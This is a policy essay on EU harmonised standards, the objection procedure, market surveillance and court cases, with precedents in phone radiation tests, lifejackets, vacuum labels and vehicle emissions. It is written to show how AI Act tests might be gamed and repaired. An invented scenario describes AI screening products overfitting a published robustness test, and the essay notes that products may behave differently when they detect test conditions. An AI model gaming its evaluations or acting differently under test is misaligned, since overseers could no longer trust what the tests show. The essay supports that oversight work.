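"A few millimetres" is a strange phrase to put in a legal test, and it took a separate guide to set the distance at 5 mm. Still, the warning worked. Under the old rule, ANFR had found no phones to act against. In 2017, when most phones were being tested at 5 mm or less, it found seven of 69 above the trunk limit. Two were taken off sale and recalled, and the makers of the other five fixed them with software updates.

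A new version of the standard followed, and the Commission cited it in November 2017. It allowed any distance from 0 to 5 mm, so makers still had a choice within a smaller range. In July 2019 ANSES recommended measuring at contact, and on 23 September 2020 France objected again. This time it relied on the newer radio directive, which requires makers to assess safety under "reasonably foreseeable" conditions of use. France asked the Commission to start revising the standard without waiting for the next committee meeting. The Commission put the notice online on 1 October and took comments until 2 November.

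The Commission appears never to have published a decision on the second objection. An amendment that it cited in December 2023 kept the 5 mm distance, and ANFR's *Rapport mesures DAS 2023* records that all 70 phones the agency checked for trunk exposure that year were still measured at that distance. The amendment that finally required phones to be tested in contact with the body was out for comment by March 2024, when Slovenia's public enquiry ended according to SIST's *Product standard to demonstrate the compliance of wireless communication devices* (2025). CENELEC approved the amendment in September 2025.

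In September 2026, just under six years after the objection, the European Commission cited the amended standard. It used its ordinary citation power and didn't mention France. France got the change it wanted twelve years after first complaining, though some phones can still use the 5 mm version during the transition.

Meanwhile, the remaining 5 mm caused a dispute over the iPhone 12. Apple said its phone had passed an ANFR test at 5 mm in December 2021. A laboratory working for ANFR measured 5.74 W/kg at contact, above the limb limit of 4 W/kg. In the 2025 decision reproduced by Europalov, the Commission held that although the standard allowed 0 to 5 mm, testers should use whichever distance gives the higher reading. That interpretation would have closed the gap years earlier if everyone had adopted it, but ANFR's own trunk tests in 2023 suggest that regulators hadn't.

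The same dispute exposed a newer weakness in the testing standard, which had no method for phones that adjust their power when they sense movement. The iPhone 12 reduces its power when it senses movement because this suggests that someone is holding or carrying it. Apple said that a phone clamped to a dummy gives a misleadingly high reading because it doesn't move, and proposed attaching a motor to shake it. ANFR refused because it considered this an artificial way to pass, and the Commission agreed. ANFR and Apple had to negotiate a test method. Drafters of AI tests should expect similar arguments about products that adjust their behavior to the conditions they detect.

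### The lifejacket standards: an accident as evidence

Sweden's objection in September 2014, unlike France's, followed a workplace accident. An employee fell into cold water, and their automatic lifejacket failed to inflate. Swedish investigators found that the gas cartridge had worked partly loose during use. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1217* (2019), which describes the case, also reports that the Swedish authority had received reports of other incidents and found loose cartridges in several other jackets.

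Sweden argued that three lifejacket standards lacked any requirement to keep the cartridge from coming loose. CEN's technical committee replied that the standards were fine and the jacket was defective. It thought a proper risk assessment would have led the maker to choose a better inflation device. Sweden answered that the maker had followed the relevant clauses when designing the jacket. The Commission sided with Sweden, concluding that products built to the standards had still caused accidents.

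That exchange would probably recur with an AI test, with the committee blaming the product and the objector having to show that it had complied. A government preparing an objection should therefore collect each developer's test report and declaration of conformity as carefully as it collects evidence of the failures.

The remedy was narrower than the one for phones. In July 2019 the Commission kept the standards' citations but removed the presumption for a list of clauses on design, inherent risks and protection against drowning. By then the law behind the citations had been replaced, and the standards had stopped conferring any presumption almost three months earlier, on 21 April 2019.

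So an accident proved the flaw but didn't speed up the decision. The decision on lifejackets took 58 months and the one on phones took 21, even though ANFR notes that the exposure limits for phones include a safety factor of 50. I suspect the remedy partly explains the difference.

A standard can specify a shorter measuring distance in one sentence, and any laboratory can apply it, whereas a secure cartridge needs a new design requirement and a way to test it.

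### How often governments object, and how long they wait

The European Commission's *Notification system* page lists 43 notices of objections between June 2013 and December 2025, or about three and a half a year. Sorted by product, they look like this:

| Product | Notices | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Construction products | 11 | 2015 (10), 2025 |
| Household electrical appliances | 8 | 2014 (2), 2015 (2), 2016, 2023 (3) |
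| Machinery, tools and vehicles | 7 | 2018, 2020, 2022 (3), 2023, 2025 |
| Protective equipment | 4 | 2013, 2014, 2020, 2023 |
| Toys | 3 | 2017, 2020, 2024 |
| Gas appliances | 3 | 2023 (3) |
| Medical devices, including condoms | 3 | 2014, 2015, 2016 |
| Mobile phones | 2 | 2014, 2020 |
| Water meters and safety valves | 2 | 2016, 2017 |

The busiest years were 2015, with 13 notices, and 2023, with eight. There were none in 2019 or 2021, and between one and five in every other year. The Commission posted ten of the 2015 notices on a single day, all for construction products, so the peak is weak evidence of how often governments normally object.

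The list leaves out France's objection of July 2014. The phone entry for 2014 concerns a different standard, for phones held to the ear. Some standards also appear more than once, because two notices can concern the same text.

None of the 43 notices is about software. Most concern products with physical hazards, such as blades, heat and gas. A government that objected to an AI test would have no close precedent. Officials used to checking whether a guard covers a blade would have to assess a statistical argument about test items.

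Revising a standard doesn't always prevent further objections. For lifejackets, condoms and toys, one version of a standard drew an objection and so did a later version. The list doesn't give the grounds, so the later objections may have been about something new.

Few of these cases have a traceable ending:

| Standard | Objection | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones near the body, 2013 version | July 2014 | Warning, April 2016 | 21 months |
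| Inflatable lifejackets | September 2014 | Presumption removed for some clauses, July 2019 | 58 months |
| Phones near the body, 2017 version | September 2020 | Amended standard cited, September 2026 | 71 months |
| Household appliances, general safety | Notice in June 2023 | Citation still in place, July 2024 | At least 12 months |

The last row comes from the list of cited standards in EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's database of legal texts. Two decisions and two unresolved cases are too few for an average, and quick, uncontroversial cases may be harder to trace. But these examples show that an objector can wait several years even when they turn out to be right.

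In both decided cases the Commission chose a restriction over withdrawal. This makes sense given the harms compared in the previous section. A restriction leaves the sound parts of a standard in force, so a mistaken restriction does less harm than a mistaken withdrawal, and the Commission should need less evidence to impose it.

### An invented objection to an AI robustness test

Suppose JTC 21 writes a robustness test for software that screens job applicants. The test uses 1,000 published pairs of CVs, and the two CVs in each pair differ only in something irrelevant, such as layout or a spelling mistake. To pass, the software must reach the same decision on both CVs in at least 98% of pairs. The Commission cites the standard in September 2027, and the high-risk rules apply from that December.

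In spring 2028, rejected applicants complain to a national authority that reformatting their CVs changed the result. The authority obtains three products that passed the test and writes 1,000 new pairs. Each product scores about 99% on the published pairs and 91% on the new ones. A product built before the test came out scores 93% on both sets, so the new pairs don't seem to be harder. A second batch gives the same result in September.

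The authority's government objects in October 2028. In its note, the government identifies the AI Act's robustness requirement, shows that the standard is presented as covering it, and attaches the three developers' test reports. Without using the word "cheating" anywhere in the note, it argues that products which followed every clause change their decisions on 9% of new pairs, although the standard's limit is 2%.

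The Commission posts a notice in November and takes comments for four weeks. Developers say that the new pairs are unrealistic. JTC 21 replies, much as the lifejacket committee did, that the three products are badly made and the standard isn't at fault. In response, the government cites the older product's scores and offers to let JTC 21 write a third batch of pairs. The AI Act's committee of national representatives then discusses the case.

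From this point, the dates depend on which precedent the Commission follows. For the revision, the table uses 19 months, the time between the 2016 warning on phones and the citation of the 2017 version.

| Step | At the pace of the first phone objection | At the pace of the lifejacket objection |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| Objection | October 2028 | October 2028 |
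| Commission's decision | July 2030 | August 2033 |
| Citation of a revised test | February 2032 | March 2035 |

These dates assume that any law Parliament and the Council adopt to replace Regulation 1025/2012 keeps a similar procedure. Even in the faster column, developers can rely on the broken test for 21 months after the objection, long enough for the models in their products to change three or four times.

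The Commission would probably prefer a restriction again, but it would be harder to write than the one for phones. Any laboratory can move a phone closer to a dummy. If the Commission removed the presumption for products tested only on the published pairs, a developer who wanted it would need unpublished pairs of known difficulty, which somebody would have to write, store and renew. Until those pairs existed, the restriction would amount to withdrawing the robustness test.

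The government could instead do what France did in 2020 and press for a revision straight away. If JTC 21 agreed on the fix, the revised test could be in force by early 2030, before the Commission had decided on the objection. But of the two routes, only the objection could remove the presumption without JTC 21's cooperation.

The easiest time to object would have been the summer of 2027, between the standard's publication and its citation. The standard would not yet have given a presumption of conformity, and the Commission could have refused citation even if other governments objected. The authority would have had no gamed product to show as evidence, but it could have made one. With the published pairs and a few weeks, a small team could have trained a mediocre screening program to pass, then shown how it performed on new CVs. EN 18286 was cited three months after its adoption, so the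 team would have needed to start during the public enquiry.

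## Market surveillance, common specifications and the courts

There are ways to challenge a bad test besides a formal objection. A national authority can act against a product that passed it, the Commission can sometimes write its own test, and companies and citizens can go to court. Most of these routes either lead back to Article 11 or leave the test in force.

### From a risky product to a faulty standard

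Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale and can order them off the market. Mishcon's *Article 79*, a law firm's copy of that article of the AI Act, sets out what an authority must do when it has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must evaluate the system against all the Act's requirements. If the system falls short, the authority gives the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.

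The notification must indicate the cause, and Article 79(6) lists four possible causes. Point (c) is "shortcomings in the harmonised standards". An authority can therefore record that a product was unsafe because the test was bad, without going through its government as ANFR had to.

Authorities in other countries and the Commission then have three months to object to the ban. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must also act against the system. If an authority objects, or the Commission thinks the ban breaks EU law, the Union safeguard procedure begins. *Article 81* gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide whether the ban was justified. If it was, and the fault lies in the standard, the Commission "shall apply the procedure provided for in Article 11".

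So this route leads back to Article 11, with the advantage that the Commission must start the procedure even if no government has asked. Otherwise, it apparently can't open an objection to a cited AI standard by itself.

A bad test can easily go unreported, though. If the company fixes its product in time, the authority doesn't ban it and never has to send the notification that names the cause. This could happen often with AI, because a developer can retrain a model on the failures the authority found. The product may improve a little, but every other developer can still use the weak test.

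The report may also go nowhere if every country agrees with the ban. The duty to apply Article 11 comes in the article on disputed bans, after the Commission has evaluated the measure. When nobody objects, there is no evaluation. A lawyer could argue that a ban that counts as justified by default should have the same effect, but the text doesn't clearly support this. An authority that wants the Commission to review the standard might, oddly, be better off if a neighbour complains. (Its government can still file an ordinary objection.)

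A cautious authority could also avoid the question by using Article 82 of the Act, which lets it order measures against a high-risk system that complies with the law but is still dangerous. The authority then does not have to overturn the presumption of conformity, and its order implies that nothing was wrong with the standard.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which contains the amendments of July 2026, makes the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, the only supervisor of most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. For example, the AI Office would supervise software for screening job applicants if OpenAI sold it, but a national authority would supervise similar software that a small company built on OpenAI's model. The national authority can ask the AI Office to look into a system, and the AI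 Office must reply within four months, though it may decline. The duty in Article 81 concerns "national" measures, so it is unclear whether a finding by the AI Office that a standard was at fault would also trigger Article 11.

No authority has used this route against a high-risk AI system, because the requirements for those systems don't apply until December 2027. The iPhone 12 case gives some idea of the pace under older rules, as the Commission took until 2025 to decide on ANFR's 2023 order. The AI Act's six-month limit should make that step faster, but formal objections under Article 11 still have no deadline. The EU's evaluation found such objections lengthy, complex and inefficient, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy* (2025).

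In the invented case of the CV-screening test, suppose the authority had acted against the three products in October 2028 instead of waiting for its government to object to the standard. It could have banned them at home by the end of that month. If another country had objected, the Commission would have had until the end of April 2029 to decide on the bans. It would have turned to the standard only after that decision, and at the pace of the first phone objection it would have finished in January 2031, six months later than with a direct objection. But the three bad products would have left the market in the meantime. A country can act against products and object to the standard at the same time, and it probably should.

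### Whether the Commission can write its own test

Common specifications, which the Commission writes itself, would be an attractive replacement for a gamed test because they confer the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The European Commission's *Article 41* allows them only if two conditions hold.

First, the Commission must have requested a standard and failed to get a satisfactory one, because no standards body accepted the request, the standard wasn't delivered by the deadline, it insufficiently addresses fundamental rights concerns, or it doesn't comply with the request. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering the relevant requirement, and the Commission must not expect to publish one "within a reasonable period".

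A gamed test could meet the first condition. If software passed a bias test but still discriminated against women, the Commission could say that the standard didn't adequately address fundamental rights. A missed deadline would also be enough, even if the standard itself had no flaws.

The second condition prevents the Commission from using Article 41 when a standard has been gamed, because the standard's reference is still in the Official Journal. The Commission would first have to remove the reference, which normally requires an Article 11 decision. A standard arguably still "covers" robustness after its test stops measuring it, since coverage elsewhere in the system depends on which requirements a standard is written to support. If the Commission could decide by itself that a standard had stopped covering those requirements, it could avoid the objection procedure whenever it liked.

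The Commission may not have to remove the whole citation. Article 41 deals with requirements one at a time, and the Commission repeals only the parts of its specifications that a newly cited standard covers. If it kept the standard's citation but withdrew the presumption of conformity for the robustness clause, as it did for some lifejacket clauses, no cited standard would then cover robustness. This reading seems right, though nobody has tested it.

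Even then, the Commission would have to show that it didn't expect a new standard within a reasonable period, and the Act doesn't define how long that is. A promise from JTC 21 to deliver a revised test in 14 months might well be reasonable. But an average harmonised standard takes about six years from the first work on a request to citation, and even a revision that needed no new request could take almost four. The Commission could lose most of that time by waiting. Under a recital reproduced on Springlex, it should also consider whether a delay is due to technical complexity before contemplating common specifications, and the developers of a robustness test could nearly always say that it was.

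The Commission has more freedom to act before it cites a flawed standard than afterwards. Article 41 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 41*, and the July amendments didn't postpone it. No cited standard covers accuracy or robustness yet, so if the draft standards were badly delayed, the Commission could write those tests itself. Once it cites a standard, it can't do so until the citation is restricted or removed.

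(General-purpose models are a separate case. Article 41 extends to them, but the Commission's request to the standards bodies left them out. Until it asks for a standard on those obligations, the first condition can't be met.)

### What the Commission intends

The Commission doesn't seem to want to use this power for AI. MLex's undated report *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* says that the Commission was "currently not considering" common specifications under the Act. In April 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews that it might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies if standards were late. The Commission has since been drafting fallback guidelines, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, which reports that several standards are now expected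 only by April 2027. Guidelines can help a company understand the law, but following them doesn't give it the presumption of conformity.

The Commission is keener on common specifications in other fields. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, counts ten EU laws that already provide for them and describes a Commission proposal to add them to sixteen more. The agency is wary, noting that a request for a standard requires consultation and approval, while it is unclear who would draft common specifications, whom they would consult, or whether the Commission could reuse text from international standards without breaching copyright. The October 2026 proposal for a new standards law would clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, but The Brussels Times describes them there as a back-up for when standards aren't ready, which wouldn't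 cover a standard that is ready but has been gamed.

If the Commission wrote the rules itself, that wouldn't necessarily be quick either. The EU's 2017 medical devices law told it to adopt common specifications for products such as coloured contact lenses and liposuction equipment by May 2020, but it didn't adopt them until December 2022.

Once adopted, common specifications would be easier to repair than a standard. Any member state could send the Commission a detailed explanation of what was wrong, and the Commission could amend the text without going back to JTC 21. They would also be harder to ignore, because a developer who chose another method would have to justify it as at least equivalent. The main weakness is that the Commission must repeal its specifications when it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirement, so it would have to be sure that the new standard was harder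 to game than the old one.

### Dyson and the empty vacuum cleaner

The EU courts have dealt with codified tests in several cases, with mixed results for the people who sued:

| Case | Who started it | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson (label) | A manufacturer | October 2013 to November 2018 | The court annulled the label rules |
| Dyson (damages) | The same manufacturer | 2019 to January 2024 | No compensation |
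| James Elliott | A builder, through the Irish courts | 22 months at the EU court | The standard didn't bind the Irish court in a contract dispute |
| Public.Resource.Org | Two non-profit groups | September 2018 to March 2024 | The Commission had to reconsider public access |
| Global Garden Products | A manufacturer | August 2015 to January 2017 | The ban on its product stood |

Of these, Dyson's challenge to an energy label is the closest to a gamed AI test. From September 2014, vacuum cleaners sold in the EU had to carry a label grading their energy efficiency. The Commission's rules based the grade on tests with an empty bag or dust container. As a bag fills up in home use, air passes through it less easily, so the machine loses suction or uses more power to keep it. Dyson said its bagless cleaners didn't have this problem, but the label didn't take that into account.

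In 2015 Dyson accused its competitor BSH, the maker of Bosch and Siemens appliances, of exploiting the test. Dyson alleged that sensors in some BSH vacuum cleaners increased the motor's power as dust built up, so that a machine rated at 750 watts could draw about 1,600 in use. BSH denied wrongdoing and said the sensors were there to maintain suction. Both descriptions could be true of the same machine, because a feature that helps the customer can also widen the gap between test and use. Such a feature was lawful under the label rules.

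Dyson also challenged what BSH told its customers. In July 2018 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a seller did not mislead consumers by not telling them that the test used an empty bag. The rules fixed what the label contained, and BSH had followed them. A competitor may therefore fail if it sues the companies that benefit from a bad test.

The challenge to the rules themselves succeeded. EU law required the label to inform buyers about energy consumption "during use". The Commission defended testing with an empty container, arguing that tests with dust were not reproducible enough. The General Court, the EU's lower court, accepted this in 2015. On appeal in 2017, the Court of Justice held that the test had to come as close as possible to real conditions, which meant filling the container to some extent, while still giving scientifically valid results. The General Court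 then reconsidered the case and annulled the whole regulation in November 2018.

That reasoning would be useful to someone challenging an AI test. The Commission's reviewers also want AI tests to be reproducible, and a fixed list of public questions is about as reproducible as a test can be. Dyson's case suggests that reproducibility isn't a sufficient defence if the test is far from ordinary use. But the judgment depended on the words "during use" in the energy labelling law, and the AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems perform consistently throughout their life is similar but not identical. Dyson also challenged the Commission's own regulation, not a standard written by CENELEC.

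The remedy was also crude. The whole label disappeared in January 2019, including the grades for noise and for how much dust the machine picked up. A separate rule that capped the motor's power stayed in force, but six years later nothing had replaced the label. Having no energy grade is tolerable for a vacuum cleaner, and arguably better than having a misleading one. If a court struck out a safety test for medical AI in the same way, the regulator would immediately need another means of checking those products.

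Dyson then claimed €176 million in damages for the years in which the label had applied. The General Court refused in 2021. To win compensation from the EU, a company must show a sufficiently serious breach of the law, and the court found that the Commission's mistake did not qualify because its doubts about dust tests had been reasonable. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal. A company can therefore be right about a test for a decade and still recover none of its losses, which makes litigation an expensive option for companies smaller than Dyson.

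### What kind of law a standard is

Standards bodies are private organisations, so it was long unclear whether EU courts could rule on their texts. The Court of Justice partly answered that question in 2016 in *James Elliott Construction*. A builder had bought crushed rock to put under a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swells when exposed to air and moisture, and the floors and walls cracked. The builder paid for the repairs and sued the supplier. The contract required rock that met an Irish version of a harmonised standard, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice what legal effects the standard had.

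The court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, even though a private body wrote it. The court could therefore interpret the standard. It also held that the presumption attached to the standard didn't bind an Irish court deciding whether the seller had supplied goods of proper quality.

A hospital that bought an AI diagnostic system could sue the seller for poor performance even if the system had passed a cited test. The hospital would have to prove its case under national sales law, and any money it won would be only for itself. The test would remain in force for everyone else. Still, sellers who expected such claims would have a reason to care about more than passing the test.

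In *James Elliott*, the court interpreted a standard but did not decide whether it could strike down a standard's content. Adach lists continuing uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems behind the October 2026 proposal.

If standards are part of the law, people should presumably be able to read them without paying. Two groups that campaign for free access to legal documents, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal because it found an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that have legal effects. It did not decide whether such standards can be copyrighted.

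Being able to request the text of a cited standard helps critics of a test more than those who want to game it, since developers could always afford to buy the standard. A university group that suspects a robustness test is easy to pass can now ask for the text. However, this may be a problem for tests that rely on secret questions. If the questions were part of the cited standard, someone could argue that the public had a right to see them. It would be safer for a committee to describe in the standard how to produce the questions, and leave the questions themselves to whoever runs the test.

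The ruling has also made it harder to replace tests. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC sell their standards and don't want the EU to give them away. Kommerskollegium reported that the two bodies had let no harmonised standard based on their texts go forward for citation since March 2024, and that they were in litigation with the Commission. While the dispute lasts, JTC 21 can't rely on being able to replace a gamed test with an international one.

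### Who could sue over an AI test

In *Global Garden Products*, Latvia banned an Italian company's electric lawnmower as unsafe, and the Commission found the ban justified under the safeguard procedure for machinery. The company, which had relied on an earlier version of the lawnmower standard, asked the General Court to annul the Commission's decision and lost. A maker can rely on the presumption of conformity only while the version of the standard it followed still confers it. After that, the maker may still be able to show that its product is safe, but only by showing directly that it meets the law's requirements.

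In the same judgment, the General Court observed that the Commission's decisions on publishing harmonised standards are legal acts that people can challenge. So although nobody can easily sue CENELEC over a test's wording, a company that objects to a test could ask the court to annul the Commission's decision to cite it.

The time limit makes this of little use against gaming. A challenger must sue within about two months of publication, plus a few days' grace, and gaming usually shows up long after that. The most likely challenger would be an honest developer whose product was safe but scored badly, much as Dyson believed its vacuum cleaners had. It would have to foresee the problem and sue before its rivals had finished learning how to pass the test.

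People harmed by the products face another obstacle, because anyone who isn't the addressee of a decision must show that it concerns them directly. Even the cities of Paris, Brussels and Madrid failed on this point in the litigation over on-road emission limits, so a rejected job applicant would have little chance. The applicant could instead complain to a market surveillance authority or sue the employer in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice whether the citation is valid. In *James Elliott*, the Court of Justice took 22 months to answer, and the builder had already spent years in the Irish courts before they referred the question.

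## How the European vehicle emissions test was gamed and replaced

The emissions tests for new cars are in EU regulations rather than harmonised standards, so Article 11 objections never applied to them and no outside standards body had to agree to a change. The Commission could rewrite a test itself, though national representatives had to vote on the change and Parliament and the Council could object to it. Replacing the gamed test still took about ten years, even though it should have been much easier than replacing a gamed standard. Some carmakers were gaming the new test within ten months of its introduction.

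### The laboratory cycle

The old test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a speed prescribed second by second and instruments collected the exhaust. According to TransportPolicy.net's *EU* page, the cycle lasted 1,180 seconds and covered 11 km, with an average speed of 33.6 km/h and a top speed of 120 km/h. City driving took up two-thirds of the time, with the same 195-second sequence repeated four times at no more than 50 km/h. A faster 400-second section followed.

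The preparation also made the test easier. According to DieselNet, the car first stood for at least six hours at 20 to 30 °C, so the engine never started in freezing temperatures. Until 2000, the car then idled for 40 seconds before sampling began, so the test missed the period just after a cold start, when exhaust treatment works worst. The air conditioning stayed off throughout.

All this made the test easy to reproduce, which regulators wanted. It also let engineers know years in advance how fast the car would be going in the 400th second of the test, and roughly what the temperature would be.

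### How carmakers lowered their figures lawfully

The European Environment Agency's *Flexibilities in the NEDC test* divides the tricks into those affecting the coast-down test and those affecting the approval test. In a coast-down test, the maker lets a car roll freely on a track to measure air and tyre resistance, and the laboratory then sets its rollers to reproduce that resistance. Makers could pump the tyres up hard and tape over gaps in the bodywork. In the approval test, they could start with a full battery, so that the engine didn't have to charge it, and run the test at the warm end of the allowed temperature range. They could also declare a carbon dioxide (CO2) figure up to 4% below the laboratory's measurement.

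None of these tricks lowers the official figure much by itself, but ten tricks worth 2% each multiply it by 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The figure falls by 18%, and the car then emits 22% more on the road than the official figure. An inspector who assessed each trick separately might not find any of them worth banning.

### How large the gap became

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, has tracked the test-to-use gap for CO2 since cars registered in 2001. For each car it calculates

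gap = (real emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

and then averages across the fleet, giving popular models more weight. Real emissions come from fuel use. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, multiply a petrol car's consumption in litres per 100 km by 22.78 to get grams of CO2 per kilometre. A car that burns 1,300 litres over 20,000 km uses 6.5 litres per 100 km and so emits 148 g/km. If its official figure is 125 g/km, the gap is 18%.

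The older data come from German drivers who log their fuel use on a website. The newer data also include readings from meters inside the cars. The figures below leave out plug-in hybrids. WLTP is the laboratory test that replaced the NEDC.

| Year of registration | Official test | Gap, drivers' logs | Gap, on-board meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | 4% | – |
| 2016 | NEDC | 37% | – |
| 2018 | NEDC | 30% | – |
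| 2018 | WLTP | 8% | – |
| 2021 | WLTP | 11% | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | 12% | 19% |

The NEDC barely changed after 2000, so its mildness can explain a gap between official and real emissions but not the gap's ninefold growth. The cars or their preparation must also have changed. Some of these changes were innocent, since air conditioning became more common and stop-start systems save more fuel in a test with a lot of idling. The effect on policy was still large. Between 2009 and 2020, average official emissions fell by 26% but real emissions fell by only 12%, so more than half of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

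Carmakers objected that drivers who report their own fuel use aren't fully representative, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. This was a reasonable worry, but the self-reports seem to have understated the gap between test and real-world fuel use, which favoured the carmakers. On-board meters in millions of cars show a larger gap, probably because they include company cars, whose drivers tend to burn more fuel than private owners. The inclusion of company cars may also explain why an older ICCT study put the NEDC gap at 42%, the figure in carsales' *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens*.

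### Software that behaved differently in the test

Volkswagen's fraud concerned nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs, and had little to do with the CO2 gap. Regulators could have known since 1998 that an engine may have one setting for the test and another for the road. In October of that year, seven makers of heavy diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled with the US government over software that detected steady motorway driving, which the official test cycle hardly contained. The software then changed the fuel injection to save fuel, which raised NOx emissions to as much as three times the permitted level. The companies paid $83.4 million in penalties and agreed to spend far more on cleaner engines. They also had to meet limits outside the test cycle.

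In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars driven on American roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) had commissioned the work, expecting diesels sold in America to be clean enough to serve as an example for Europe. Two of the cars were Volkswagens that had passed the laboratory test, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit.

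Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but the update made little difference when regulators retested them in 2015. The company confessed only after the regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's diesels, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made the case public on 18 September 2015. The cars' software used steering, speed, running time and air pressure to detect whether the car was on test rollers. In the Golf Plus sold in Europe, it used Mode 1 in the laboratory and Mode 0 on the road, according to *Case C-873/19 Deutsche Umwelthilfe eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland*.

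A carmaker could get much of the same effect without detecting the test. Agence Europe's *EU law protects special interests of purchaser of a motor vehicle* describes a dispute over a Mercedes whose software reduced exhaust-gas recirculation, which limits NOx, in cold weather. Laboratory tests were never run in the cold, so they didn't reveal the reduction. Carmakers could defend it as engine protection, which is much harder to do for a switch between two modes.

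EU law had banned such "defeat devices" since 2007. But enforcing the ban depended on detecting them, and European approval authorities tested cars in the laboratory, where defeat devices are designed to avoid detection.

### From first evidence to mandatory use

The replacement had two parts. The first, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), is a longer and faster laboratory test. Green NCAP's *WLTC Test Procedure v3.0.0* lists durations for its four phases that add up to 30 minutes, and Volkswagen's *New standards for consumption values* gives an average speed of about 47 km/h and a temperature of 23 °C. The second is a road test that measures pollutants but does not produce the official CO2 figure. A technician attaches portable instruments to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes through a mix of city, country and motorway traffic. The rules limit the route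 and the weather, but nobody can know in advance how fast the car will be going at a given second.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1998 | US engine makers settle over test-specific software |
| 2001 | The ICCT's series begins, with a gap of 4% |
| 2007 | Parliament and the Council set a diesel NOx limit of 80 mg/km and tell the Commission to adapt the test if it stops reflecting real driving |
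| 2008 | Work on the WLTP is under way at the United Nations |
| 2011 | The Joint Research Centre reports high NOx from diesel cars on the road; a Commission working group starts on a road test |
| 2012 | A draft WLTP cycle exists |
| March 2014 | The UN's vehicle forum adopts the WLTP |
| May 2014 | West Virginia University reports its results |
| September 2015 | The US accuses Volkswagen |
| March–April 2016 | The EU adopts the road test and its NOx limits |
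| September 2017 | Both tests become mandatory for new models |
| September 2018 | The WLTP becomes mandatory for all new cars |
| September 2019 | The road limits become mandatory for all new cars |

Technical work probably took up most of the time before March 2014. The WLTP's drafters had to collect driving data from several continents and agree on a cycle for very different vehicles. The draft titled *WLTP 2012*, for example, sorts cars into three classes by power relative to weight. After adoption, the EU still had the tedious job of converting CO2 targets written for the NEDC, because a car gets a different figure in each test.

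The delay in introducing the road test is harder to excuse. The Joint Research Centre was already testing cars on the road with working portable instruments in 2011, six years before the limits took effect. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that technical complexity alone did not explain the delay, and that the Commission and governments had also wanted to spare the industry after the financial crisis. The timing supports this. The working group had been discussing the test for nearly five years when the Volkswagen scandal broke. National representatives then agreed on the limits within six weeks, although they made them much looser to do so.

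### The conformity factors

On the road, a diesel car didn't have to meet the limit of 80 mg/km. It had to meet the limit multiplied by a "conformity factor", which was 2.1 to begin with:

80 mg/km × 2.1 = 168 mg/km

The factor was to fall to 1.5, or 120 mg/km, in 2020 for new models and in 2021 for all new cars. The Commission had proposed 1.6 and then 1.2, but the national representatives wanted higher factors.

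There was a technical case for some allowance, because portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory ones. The rules put this uncertainty at half the limit, or 40 mg/km. The other 48 of the 88 extra milligrams allowed in the first stage gave the industry time. Even the 40 may have been generous, since the Commission later reduced the final factor to 1.43 and then to 1.1, which allows 88 mg/km in total. Still, a road limit of 168 mg/km was a real improvement on having none. Road tests that the ICCT collected in 2014 had found modern diesels emitting about seven times the laboratory limit on average.

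Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in the General Court and won in December 2018. The court held that the Commission had power only over the test, but had in effect raised the 80 mg/km limit set by Parliament and the Council. BusinessGreen's *EU ordered to strengthen car emissions tests in 'landmark' court ruling* reported that the concession had followed industry lobbying. The court left the factors in force temporarily so that the EU could replace them lawfully.

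Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In June 2021 the Court of Justice's adviser on the case, Advocate General Michal Bobek, recommended rejecting the appeals and agreed that the Commission had changed the limits illegally, according to Agence Europe's *Dieselgate*. When the judges ruled in January 2022, they considered only whether the regulation directly affected the cities' legal position, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022) explains. They did not decide whether the Commission had acted illegally.

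The cities had argued that the regulation directly concerned them because an EU directive forbids member states to restrict the "circulation on the road" of vehicles that meet the EU's requirements. They said this would prevent them from banning a car that emitted 168 mg/km. The Court of Justice read those words as protecting a car's access to the market, not its later use, so the cities could still restrict traffic and the regulation didn't directly concern them. The cities therefore lost, and the factors survived with no final ruling on whether they were legal.

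A margin of error can weaken a pass mark without anyone saying so. This could easily happen with an AI standard. If the standard allowed 2% harmful answers and a "measurement tolerance" of another 2%, a developer could design for 4%. The standard should state the tolerance separately, with the evidence for it, and reduce it when measurements improve.

### Inflated results under the new test

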